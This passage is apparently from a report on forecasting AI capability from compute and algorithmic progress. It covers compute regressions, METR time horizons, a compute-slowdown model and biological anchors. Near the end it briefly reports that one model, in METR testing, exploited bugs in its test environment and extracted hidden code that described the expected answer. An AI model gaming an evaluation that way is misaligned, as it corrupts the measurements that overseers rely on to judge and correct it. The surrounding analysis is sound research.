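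The slope also depends on which models are included in the regression. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, b was only 0.47, so a tenfold increase in compute takes a model from 50% to just 61%. Dividing this group's period effect of 0.80 by the flatter slope gives a 51-fold gain from shared progress, compared with 7.5-fold in the full sample. These estimates come from 61 models and have wide margins of error. But forecasting the frontier requires the slope for large models, and by these estimates the full-sample slope would overstate the effect of compute and understate the contribution of algorithms.

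Finally, the regression leaves out reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) because the data do not include the compute they use for this reasoning. Adding the ten reasoning models that had scores lowered the estimate of how much frontier progress depends on compute.

Even with the right slope, compute leaves much of a model's score unexplained. Among models from the major developers, after accounting for developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. Training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, so this spread equals 2.3 to 2.7 years of growth. If the two models had the same compute, one would score about 35% and the other about 65%. On a mathematics benchmark, the spread was 186-fold. So even a forecaster who knows the exact size of next year's largest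 training run can't predict precisely how well the model will do. The best of several models is easier to predict than any single one, because developers can discard disappointing runs.

### One scale from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful only while models are on the steep part of its curve, which may be a year or two. To follow capability for longer, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and related them with the same S-shaped function:

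score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 (capability 1.60) would score 31% and GPT-5 (2.65) would score 79%. Models tested on different benchmarks can be compared as long as enough other models were tested on both. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models, and fixed the zero point by setting the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, continually updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

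One number cannot capture everything a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the scale predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. But the fit uses no information about dates or compute, so the roughly linear rise in capability with log compute is not built into the method.

To estimate the link, Ho and colleagues wrote

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

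where k is the return to compute and b now stands for the quality of a model's algorithms. Their central estimate of k is 0.168, which means that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. If frontier compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it contributed another 0.25 units, and the two parts add up to the 0.55 units a year by which frontier capability actually rose. On this account algorithms did slightly more than half of the work, while Mertens and colleagues found that compute did nearly all of it.

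The interval around the factor of 6 is wide, from 1 to 50, because the slope k is in the denominator of an exponent, so small differences in k change the result a lot. Compute requirements fell 4-fold a year using the slope from Meta's LLaMA 2 models (0.20) and 20-fold using the slope from LLaMA 3.1 (0.12).

### Why compute and the calendar are hard to separate

Suppose that capability depends on compute with slope k, and that algorithms add g units a year. If compute grows at a constant rate r, measured in natural logarithms, then

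capability = k × r × t + g × t + constant = (k × r + g) × t + constant

A regression on such data can estimate the sum k × r + g but can't separate k × r from g. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, r is 1.5 and the sum is 0.55, so k could be anything from zero, if algorithms produced all the gains, to 0.37, if compute did. If compute growth slowed to a doubling each year, the predicted gain would be 0.25 units a year with a k of 0.37, but still 0.55 with a k of zero.

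Real compute does not grow perfectly smoothly, so a regression can still estimate k, but only from models whose compute lies above or below the trend for their date. If log compute and date have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error on k is about three times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Statisticians call this problem collinearity.

A high correlation between compute and capability over time is also weak evidence that one causes the other, because any two series that rise steadily over the same years correlate almost perfectly. A child's height on each birthday from 2019 to 2025 would correlate with frontier capability about as closely as training compute did. It is more informative to remove the trends first and check whether capability rose faster when compute grew faster than usual, though steady growth leaves few such periods. Another check is to compare how well date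 and compute predict the capability of later models.

Ho and colleagues report several analyses of the same capability scores, and the results show how much the method matters.

| How they estimated the return to compute | Capability per tenfold compute | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line through all models, ignoring date | 0.51 | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
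| Lines within families of models | 0.39 | 6× | 1–50× |
| Regression on compute and date together | about 0.3 | 20× | 7–40× |

The first method overstates the effect of compute because later models have both more compute and better algorithms. The last method is meant to separate the two effects, but it relies on data in which compute and algorithmic quality rose together.

Smaller models offer a partial way out, since developers release large and small models at the same time. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as models at the 5th, so compute varied a great deal apart from the calendar. But developers chose those sizes, and they may have chosen them in light of how good their algorithms were. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out what this does to the estimates.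 (Parker Whitfill is also the lead author of the forecast under compute slowdowns.) He uses the size of the training dataset in place of total compute, and his result amounts to this:

estimated slope = true slope × (1 + covariance of log data with hidden algorithm quality ÷ variance of log data around its time trend)

If labs with better algorithms also use more data, the covariance is positive, so the regression overstates the return to data and understates algorithmic progress. If good algorithms let a lab succeed with modest amounts of data, the errors are reversed. Whitfill finds both possibilities plausible. Collinearity affects the denominator, which is the variance of data around its trend. The more closely data follow the calendar, the smaller this variance is, and the more a given amount of selection biases the estimate.

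In Whitfill's simulations, true algorithmic progress was 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden quality produced an average estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. He cautions against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously. He also compares a well-known 2024 observational study by Ho and co-authors with controlled experiments. The experiments put the exponent on data at about 0.37, and the observational study put it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the observational study overstated the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold, though the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. Whitfill's preferred remedy is experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random.

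### What model families can and cannot settle

Developers sometimes come close to running such an experiment. When Meta trains several sizes of LLaMA with the same recipe, the algorithms stay fixed while compute varies, so the slope of capability against compute within the family reflects compute alone. Ho and colleagues take their central estimate from this slope, and Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families in the same way to estimate how time horizons depend on compute.

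This approach leaves a very small sample. Ho and colleagues had only three suitable families of four models each, and they could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 gave a much lower slope than its predecessors. Families also scale differently from the frontier, because developers tend to train the small members on far more data per parameter than the large ones, whereas successive frontier models have probably kept that ratio more even. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by replacing raw compute with the compute that a model with the ideal balance of parameters and data would need for the same result.

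Another complication is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model then benefits from compute that isn't counted in its total, which makes the family's slope look too flat. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled, but developers often don't disclose distillation. When they included the known distilled models, the estimate changed little, from 6-fold to about 5-fold a year.

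The most serious limitation is that a model family shows the return to compute for only one training recipe. To go from that to a rate of algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues had to assume that better recipes raise the line relating capability to compute without changing its slope. If new algorithms help large models more than small ones, that assumption is false, and progress can't be cleanly divided into a part due to compute and a part due to algorithms.

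### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the gain from a new algorithm depends on compute by training small language models with old and new methods. They defined the gain as f(C), where a model trained the old way with compute C performs as well as one trained the new way with C ÷ f(C). For most of the changes they tested, f was a small constant. Individual improvements to the Transformer were mostly worth less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. All the changes together, including the move to the Transformer, gave a factor of 7.9 in very small models, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

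The Transformer was the big exception. Before its introduction in 2017, the standard design for language models was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token after another. Gundlach and colleagues measured how each design's prediction error fell with compute, after subtracting the part of the error that no model can remove. For the Transformer, the remaining error was proportional to C^−0.093, and for the LSTM to C^−0.067. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

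f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093) ≈ C^0.28

so every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the switch was worth a factor of about 350.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other change whose benefit grows with scale. In an influential 2020 study, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, but DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study showed that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. The old advice wasted little compute on small models and more on large ones, and correcting it had improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, comes from this change and the previous one. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period could be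 as little as 20-fold.

These are long extrapolations. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 training runs used around 100,000 times as much compute as the upper part of the experimental range. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Scale-dependent changes account for more than half of the total throughout that range, so that conclusion is more robust than the total itself.

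If developers discover nothing new but keep training Transformers with more compute each year, their algorithms improve by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. An estimate of the return to compute based on Transformer families already includes the Transformer's better scaling, so a forecast that adds a rate of algorithmic progress measured from an LSTM baseline counts the same gain twice.

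It is less clear that scale-dependence still matters for progress among Transformers. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the return to compute rose between 2022 and 2025, as it should if new algorithms helped more at larger scale. They estimated an increase, but it was not statistically significant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the past influence of such algorithms as only weak evidence against extrapolating from past progress.

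### What follows if compute slows

As in the toy example, a forecast that slows compute growth but not algorithmic progress is too optimistic if the two are linked. In the estimates above, capability rises by 0.55 units a year, 0.25 from compute and 0.30 from algorithms. If compute growth slows from 4.5-fold to twofold a year, compute's contribution falls to 0.12 units. Capability then rises by 0.41 units a year if algorithms keep their pace.

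Suppose instead that 88% of algorithmic progress slows in proportion as the growth of log compute slows. Each year, algorithms then contribute 0.16 units and capability rises by only 0.27. Capability takes about four and a half years to reach the level that the first forecast gives for three years from now. The 88% comes from a period that included a change of architecture, so it probably exaggerates the effect for the next few years. A lower share would put the date between three and four and a half years from now.

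Compute may also matter for discovering better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm with large benefits at scale can look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test. A developer who can't afford large experiments might never find it.

### Evidence for fast progress at fixed compute

Other results suggest that algorithms improve quickly even when training runs don't grow. Ho and colleagues compared earlier frontier models with later models that used about the same training compute, within a factor of 1.4. Capability at fixed compute rose by a median of 0.4 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the frontier overall, although individual estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6. They also looked for later models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a median factor of 10 a year. They consider these comparisons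 less reliable than their main method because each depends on a handful of models.

Mertens and colleagues emphasize the importance of compute at the frontier, but they also found that below the frontier, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell rapidly. Among major developers, the training compute of the smallest model that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the sample period. Distillation may account for part of this drop, since the count would exclude the compute of a larger teacher model.

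Controlled experiments give slower rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the published recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. With at most 10^19 FLOP per model, efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year. Over the six years, the newer data alone improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes alone 3.7-fold. Better data don't obviously require a bigger training run, which counts against tying all progress to scale. But Patel and Han suggest that many gains may not show up in models this small, and note that most of the newer datasets are better selections from the same web pages, which developers can't keep refining forever.

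Their rate is about half the commonly cited threefold a year. Several published estimates cluster around 3 or 4, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement is a coincidence, because some of the estimates concern the cost of training a model and others the cost of running it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing common assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

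Reasoning models are the strongest case for fast progress at fixed compute, but the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues don't include them because they only cover methods up to 2023. Ho and colleagues found that progress in frontier capability sped up in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Training compute did not accelerate comparably, so with their estimate of k, nearly all of the increase must come from something else. However, their method for detecting accelerations also gives false alarms 38% of the time on simulated data without an acceleration. GPT-5 scored 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 on their scale, a full year of progress at the average rate, even though it came out only months later and probably took less compute to train.

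However, the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled in 2025, so the company may have had much more compute for experiments. GPT-5 therefore shows that a developer can make rapid progress without a larger training run, but not what would happen if compute for experiments also stopped growing. A forecast for an investment slowdown has to account for that case, because a company short of money has to cut both experiments and training runs.

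## Forecasting METR's time horizon when compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues built their model in November 2025 for the case where a developer's training runs and experiments both slow down. They forecast the *time horizon*, a measure introduced earlier that year by the research nonprofit METR that expresses capability as a length of time instead of a test score.

### What METR measures

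Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, or has a researcher estimate the time if nobody has finished the task. AI models then attempt the same tasks, typically eight times each, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

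success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^s)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/s). If s is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if s is 0.6, it is about a tenth.

METR explains that a five-hour horizon means an AI system can complete, half of the time, tasks that take people five hours. It doesn't measure how long the system can work, and models usually finish much faster than people. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. The same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight.

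From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. A horizon has no maximum, so the link function can keep rising where a benchmark score would flatten out.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

To the quantities in their link function (the 50% horizon Y, training compute C and the algorithmic multiplier A), Whitfill and colleagues add E, the compute a developer spends on experiments. Two equations connect the four:

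Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The first is the link function, where F only has to be smooth. The second comes from the economics of research and describes how fast algorithms improve. The parameter λ sets how much experiments speed up progress. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find, meaning that each percentage gain takes more compute as algorithms improve.

The derivation has three steps, with all growth rates in logarithms.

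1. If γ is the *elasticity* of the horizon with respect to effective compute (the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%), the first equation gives growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If algorithms get ahead of experiments, this ratio falls and progress slows. If they fall behind, it speeds up. The rate settles where A^β and E^λ grow equally fast, so growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E. At current rates of compute growth, the adjustment has a half-life of some months.
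3. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, C and E grow at the same rate as the total, and so

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, so doubling training compute with the same algorithms lengthens the horizon by 37%. An earlier estimate of λ ÷ β for OpenAI is about 0.95. Together these give 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89, so doubling both training and experiment compute eventually lengthens the horizon by about 85%. On a logarithmic scale, slightly more than half of that gain comes from larger training runs and the rest from better algorithms.

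The horizon and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if γ was constant too, which makes F a power law, with Y proportional to (A × C)^γ. If F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The forecast multiplies the projected growth of compute by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, which was close to one for OpenAI, so it doesn't require separate values for γ, λ and β. But we can't conclude that compute growth drove horizon growth just because both were steady. That causal claim depends on the second equation, which Whitfill and colleagues assume.

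### What halving compute growth does

Suppose the best model has a five-hour horizon and the target is 167 hours, METR's figure for a month of work. The target is 33 times as long, so reaching it takes 5.06 doublings, or about 35 months at seven months per doubling. If R&D compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, its logarithm grows half as fast, each doubling of the horizon takes 14 months, and the target is about 71 months away.

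If algorithms kept improving at their old pace while the growth of training compute halved, the horizon would still grow at 74% of its old rate, and the wait would be 48 months. So about two-thirds of the delay in this example comes from the assumption that algorithmic progress slows along with compute.

### The check on Llama and Qwen models

If F is a power law, log horizon should be linear in log training compute among models with the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same for every set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

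The fit used 30 data points and allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own average level. A single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906), but the largest models fell below the line. Adjusting compute for each model's balance of parameters and data raised the R² to 0.949 over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though some flattening remained.

This is decent evidence that horizons follow something like a power law in compute, though Whitfill and colleagues don't claim it is decisive. The 30 points come from only two families. Because algorithms don't change within a family, the points test only the first equation, not whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.

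The slope provides another estimate of algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues divided the horizon's growth rate by γ to get the growth rate of effective compute, then subtracted the growth rate of training compute. This gave algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### The forecast under OpenAI's 2025 plan

The press reported OpenAI's spending forecast in September 2025. To convert it into FLOP, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that FLOP per dollar would improve at its past rate. In the resulting projection, compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. For the years after the forecast ends, they assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate.

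Under this plan, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. OpenAI has since raised its planned spending, which would shorten these delays.

Longer horizons suffer longer delays because more of the journey takes place after the slowdown. Suppose, again from a five-hour horizon, that compute grows at its old rate for 21 months and at half that rate afterwards:

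| Target horizon | Months on the old trend | Months with the slowdown | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 160 hours | 35 | 49 | 14 |
| 1,280 hours | 56 | 91 | 35 |

Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as setting a longer target. By METR's estimates, the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, is roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio holds, a model needs a 50% horizon of about ten months to complete one-month tasks 80% of the time.

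Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which γ falls as compute grows, to allow for the flattening among the largest Llama and Qwen models. They made γ proportional to C^ρ, with a negative ρ. If ρ were −0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would reduce γ by about a fifth. In this concave version, the slowdown delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two, because each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last. They therefore regard the delay in their main forecast as a lower bound if returns diminish.

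The concave version fits the two model families slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, but it fits the historical trend poorly. If γ had been falling while compute grew steadily, horizon growth should have slowed before 2025, but it did not.

### Labour, shares and feedback

The second equation leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add them, labour gets about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and compute one-third. Labour still accounts for little of the total growth, because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. Halving compute growth therefore cuts horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% before. In the earlier example, the wait for a one-month horizon becomes 64 months instead of 71. A company short of money would probably hire more slowly too, which would bring the cut in horizon growth back towards 50%.

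The assumption of constant shares is weaker. Whitfill and colleagues show that the formula stays exact if training and experiments grow at the same rate, or if the share of experiments equals λ ÷ β times the share of training. They find both conditions plausible, but the second requires a nearly even split when λ ÷ β is 0.95, and elsewhere they assume that training takes a tenth of R&D compute. Suppose R&D compute quadruples in a year while training's share falls from 10% to 5%. Training compute then doubles, and once algorithms have adjusted, the horizon grows about 24% more slowly than the formula predicts. If training's share instead rises to 20%, the horizon grows about 21% faster than predicted.

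The most important assumption is that research labour, including labour supplied by AI, never limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems improve the algorithms that produce better AI systems without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such a loop begins.

### The faster trend since 2024

In January 2026, METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports how quickly the horizon doubled over different periods:

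| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks lowered METR's horizon estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The change of tasks therefore explains part of the apparent acceleration, but horizons were doubling much faster than every seven months on the old tasks too. Ho and colleagues found that general capability also began to improve faster in spring 2024, which suggests that the acceleration is not limited to METR's tasks.

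Estimates of individual models' horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set contained 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where much of 2025's progress took place. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

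In March 2026, METR removed a penalty on steep curves that it had mistakenly included in its curve fitting. The penalty had made all the curves too shallow and inflated the horizon estimates for the strongest models. Removing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut at the end of a two-year trend would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to only about 92 days.

The method also behaves oddly near the top of its range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that changing Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes lowered its measured horizon from 12 hours to 9. The curve became steeper because it no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the horizon to just over 7 hours. Both results lie inside the 95% interval, but the interval is too wide for this to show that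 the estimate is precise.

The trend holds up better under reanalysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. A possible bias that remains untested is that, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, their faster times would understate the length of those tasks and could also distort the doubling time.

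By early 2026 METR was also running out of difficult tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new set nearly saturated. Cheating then became a second obstacle. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating attempts.

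### Whether compute kept up

If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, the logarithmic growth rate of R&D compute must rise 2.2-fold for the doubling time to fall from 197 to 89 days. A developer that used to quadruple its compute each year would have had to increase it about 21-fold a year. OpenAI's data-centre power capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. More efficient chips made its computing power grow somewhat faster than that, but still far less than 21-fold a year. Something other than the total quantity of R&D compute must have sped up the trend.

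A common explanation is that developers used little compute for reinforcement learning until 2024, then rapidly scaled it up towards the amount used for the initial training on text. Suppose that reinforcement learning goes from 1% to 50% of training compute in 18 months, while total training compute quadruples each year. Total compute then grows 8-fold, but compute for reinforcement learning grows 400-fold. If reinforcement learning is especially good at teaching models to complete long software tasks, horizons lengthen much faster than expected from the growth in total compute. In the equations, this looks like a burst of algorithmic progress.

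The burst has to end, because once reinforcement learning takes half of the training compute, its share can at most double. The horizon should then return to its old growth rate, but from a higher level. Two years of doubling every 89 days instead of every 197 adds 4.5 doublings, or about 2.4 years of growth at the old rate. So even if this explanation is right, every later milestone comes about 2.4 years earlier than it would have on the old trend.

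The evidence for it is mixed. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) recalls the case for expecting eight-hour horizons by August 2025 because developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. Greenblatt instead saw progress perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. The starting share is also uncertain. Dean thought that the later stages of training already took 40% of training compute in 2024, in which case their share could have little more than doubled. Developers don't publish the split, so outsiders can't check this estimate.

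More inference compute could also have contributed. Whitfill and colleagues exclude it from their compute series, so if an AI model completes longer tasks because it reasons for longer, they end up attributing the gain to algorithms.

### Readings from late 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The doubling time had therefore not returned by then to the seven months that the reinforcement-learning explanation predicts.

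This is faster than close followers of the measure had expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March, the result for Opus 4.6 had already made her forecasts look much too conservative, as Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Whitfill and colleagues' trend reaches a one-month horizon in 2029, which implies a 40-hour horizon about 14 months earlier, between late 2027 and late 2028. METR's reading came at least a year before that. New tasks may account for part of the gap, but slower compute growth cannot, because it would have made progress slower than forecast.

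METR's work at Anthropic challenges the assumption of no feedback more directly. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considers that share very uncertain. If this is right, the ratio of capability growth to compute growth is not constant, and a forecast that fixes it at its pre-2025 value will underestimate the pace of progress even if its compute projection is correct.

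Outsiders can do little to check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, proportionality may have held better than METR's account suggests.

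Naam objects mainly to the horizon itself. In data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' work, he finds that AI systems complete tasks with 80% success only up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his adjustments) and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. METR's new tests point to a similar weakness in work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A correct forecast of METR's horizon could therefore still be a poor guide to how much research AI can do.

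For the horizon alone, we can redo the slowdown calculation from the new starting point of 40 hours. Reaching a one-month horizon (167 hours) takes about 2.1 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that would happen around July 2027. If compute growth halved immediately and horizon growth halved with it, the date would be early 2028. If horizon growth instead returned to the old trend of doubling every seven months and then halved, the date would be spring 2029, still about four years before the original forecast of 2033. If AI assistance now drives much of the progress, a compute slowdown would delay the horizon by less than these proportional calculations imply, as long as that assistance still has enough compute.

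## Biological anchors: comparing affordable compute with required compute

Forecasters can study how METR's time horizon depends on compute because METR can already measure it, but they can't do this for a capability that no system has reached. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts of METR's horizon proved too conservative in 2026, faced this problem in 2020 at the funder Open Philanthropy, when she wanted to forecast when *transformative AI* would arrive. In a 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines this as AI that produces a transition as impressive as the Industrial Revolution.

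*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses a threshold instead of a fitted curve. It estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, and then when somebody could afford that much. Cotra's median date was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

### From a requirement to a date

The model has four steps.

1. Draw up a probability distribution for the training compute that transformative AI would need with the algorithms of 2020.
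2. Lower that requirement every year to allow for algorithmic progress. Cotra halved it every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis behind it.
3. Project the compute that the largest training run can afford, as its budget times FLOP per dollar. The budget is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest national economy, which grows 3% a year. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years.
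4. For each year, add up the probability of every requirement that the affordable compute meets or exceeds.

In symbols, the probability for year *t* is

Σ wᵢ × Pr(Rᵢ × aᵢ(t) ≤ S(t) × f(t))

where wᵢ is the weight on hypothesis *i*, Rᵢ its compute requirement in 2020, aᵢ(t) the fraction of that requirement left after algorithmic progress, S(t) the budget and f(t) the FLOP per dollar.

Cotra's starting value for 2025 was 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. By 2050, ten halvings of the price raise that to about 4 × 10^20. One percent of the American economy would then be about $500 billion, which buys 2 × 10^32 FLOP. If algorithmic progress has halved the compute requirement every three years since 2020, each FLOP achieves as much as about a thousand did with 2020 algorithms. The budget is then equivalent to 2 × 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ignoring the ceilings on total algorithmic gains that her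 spreadsheet also allows. Her full model gave a probability of about 46% that this would be enough.

Strictly, that is the probability that somebody could afford the training run. It does not account for whether anyone would pay for it or how long the engineering would take.

### The anchors and their weights

Biology comes in at step 1. Cotra put the brain's speed at about 10^15 FLOP per second and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much. Three of her six hypotheses combine this with the way neural networks learn:

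training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's speed, 10^16 FLOP per second. P is its number of parameters, which she estimated at about 3 × 10^14. The term K × P^α, with α about 0.8, gives the number of training examples. H is the *effective horizon*, the amount of experience in each example, measured in seconds at human speed.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model needs 10^13 examples. Training takes 10^31 FLOP if each example lasts 100 seconds, and 10^37 FLOP if each lasts 10^8 seconds, about three years. Cotra's medians ranged from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP, and she called the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

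| Hypothesis | What sets the compute requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network with examples of seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A network with examples of hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | A network with examples of months or years | 15% |
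| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | 10% |

The lifetime figure is 10^15 FLOP per second over 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP, which the allowance of 1,000 multiplies to 10^27 FLOP. For evolution, Cotra assumed the average ancestor was roughly a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second. With 10^21 of them alive at a time for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP.

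She then lowered the probability of compute requirements that companies could already have met. The largest known training run of 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar, used about 10^23 FLOP and did not produce a transformative model, so she gave lower values no probability. She also discounted values between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller discounts for higher values, arguing that some company would probably have paid for such a run if it was expected to produce a transformative model. These adjustments removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime hypothesis and 10% from the short-horizon hypothesis.

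### Her inputs against the record

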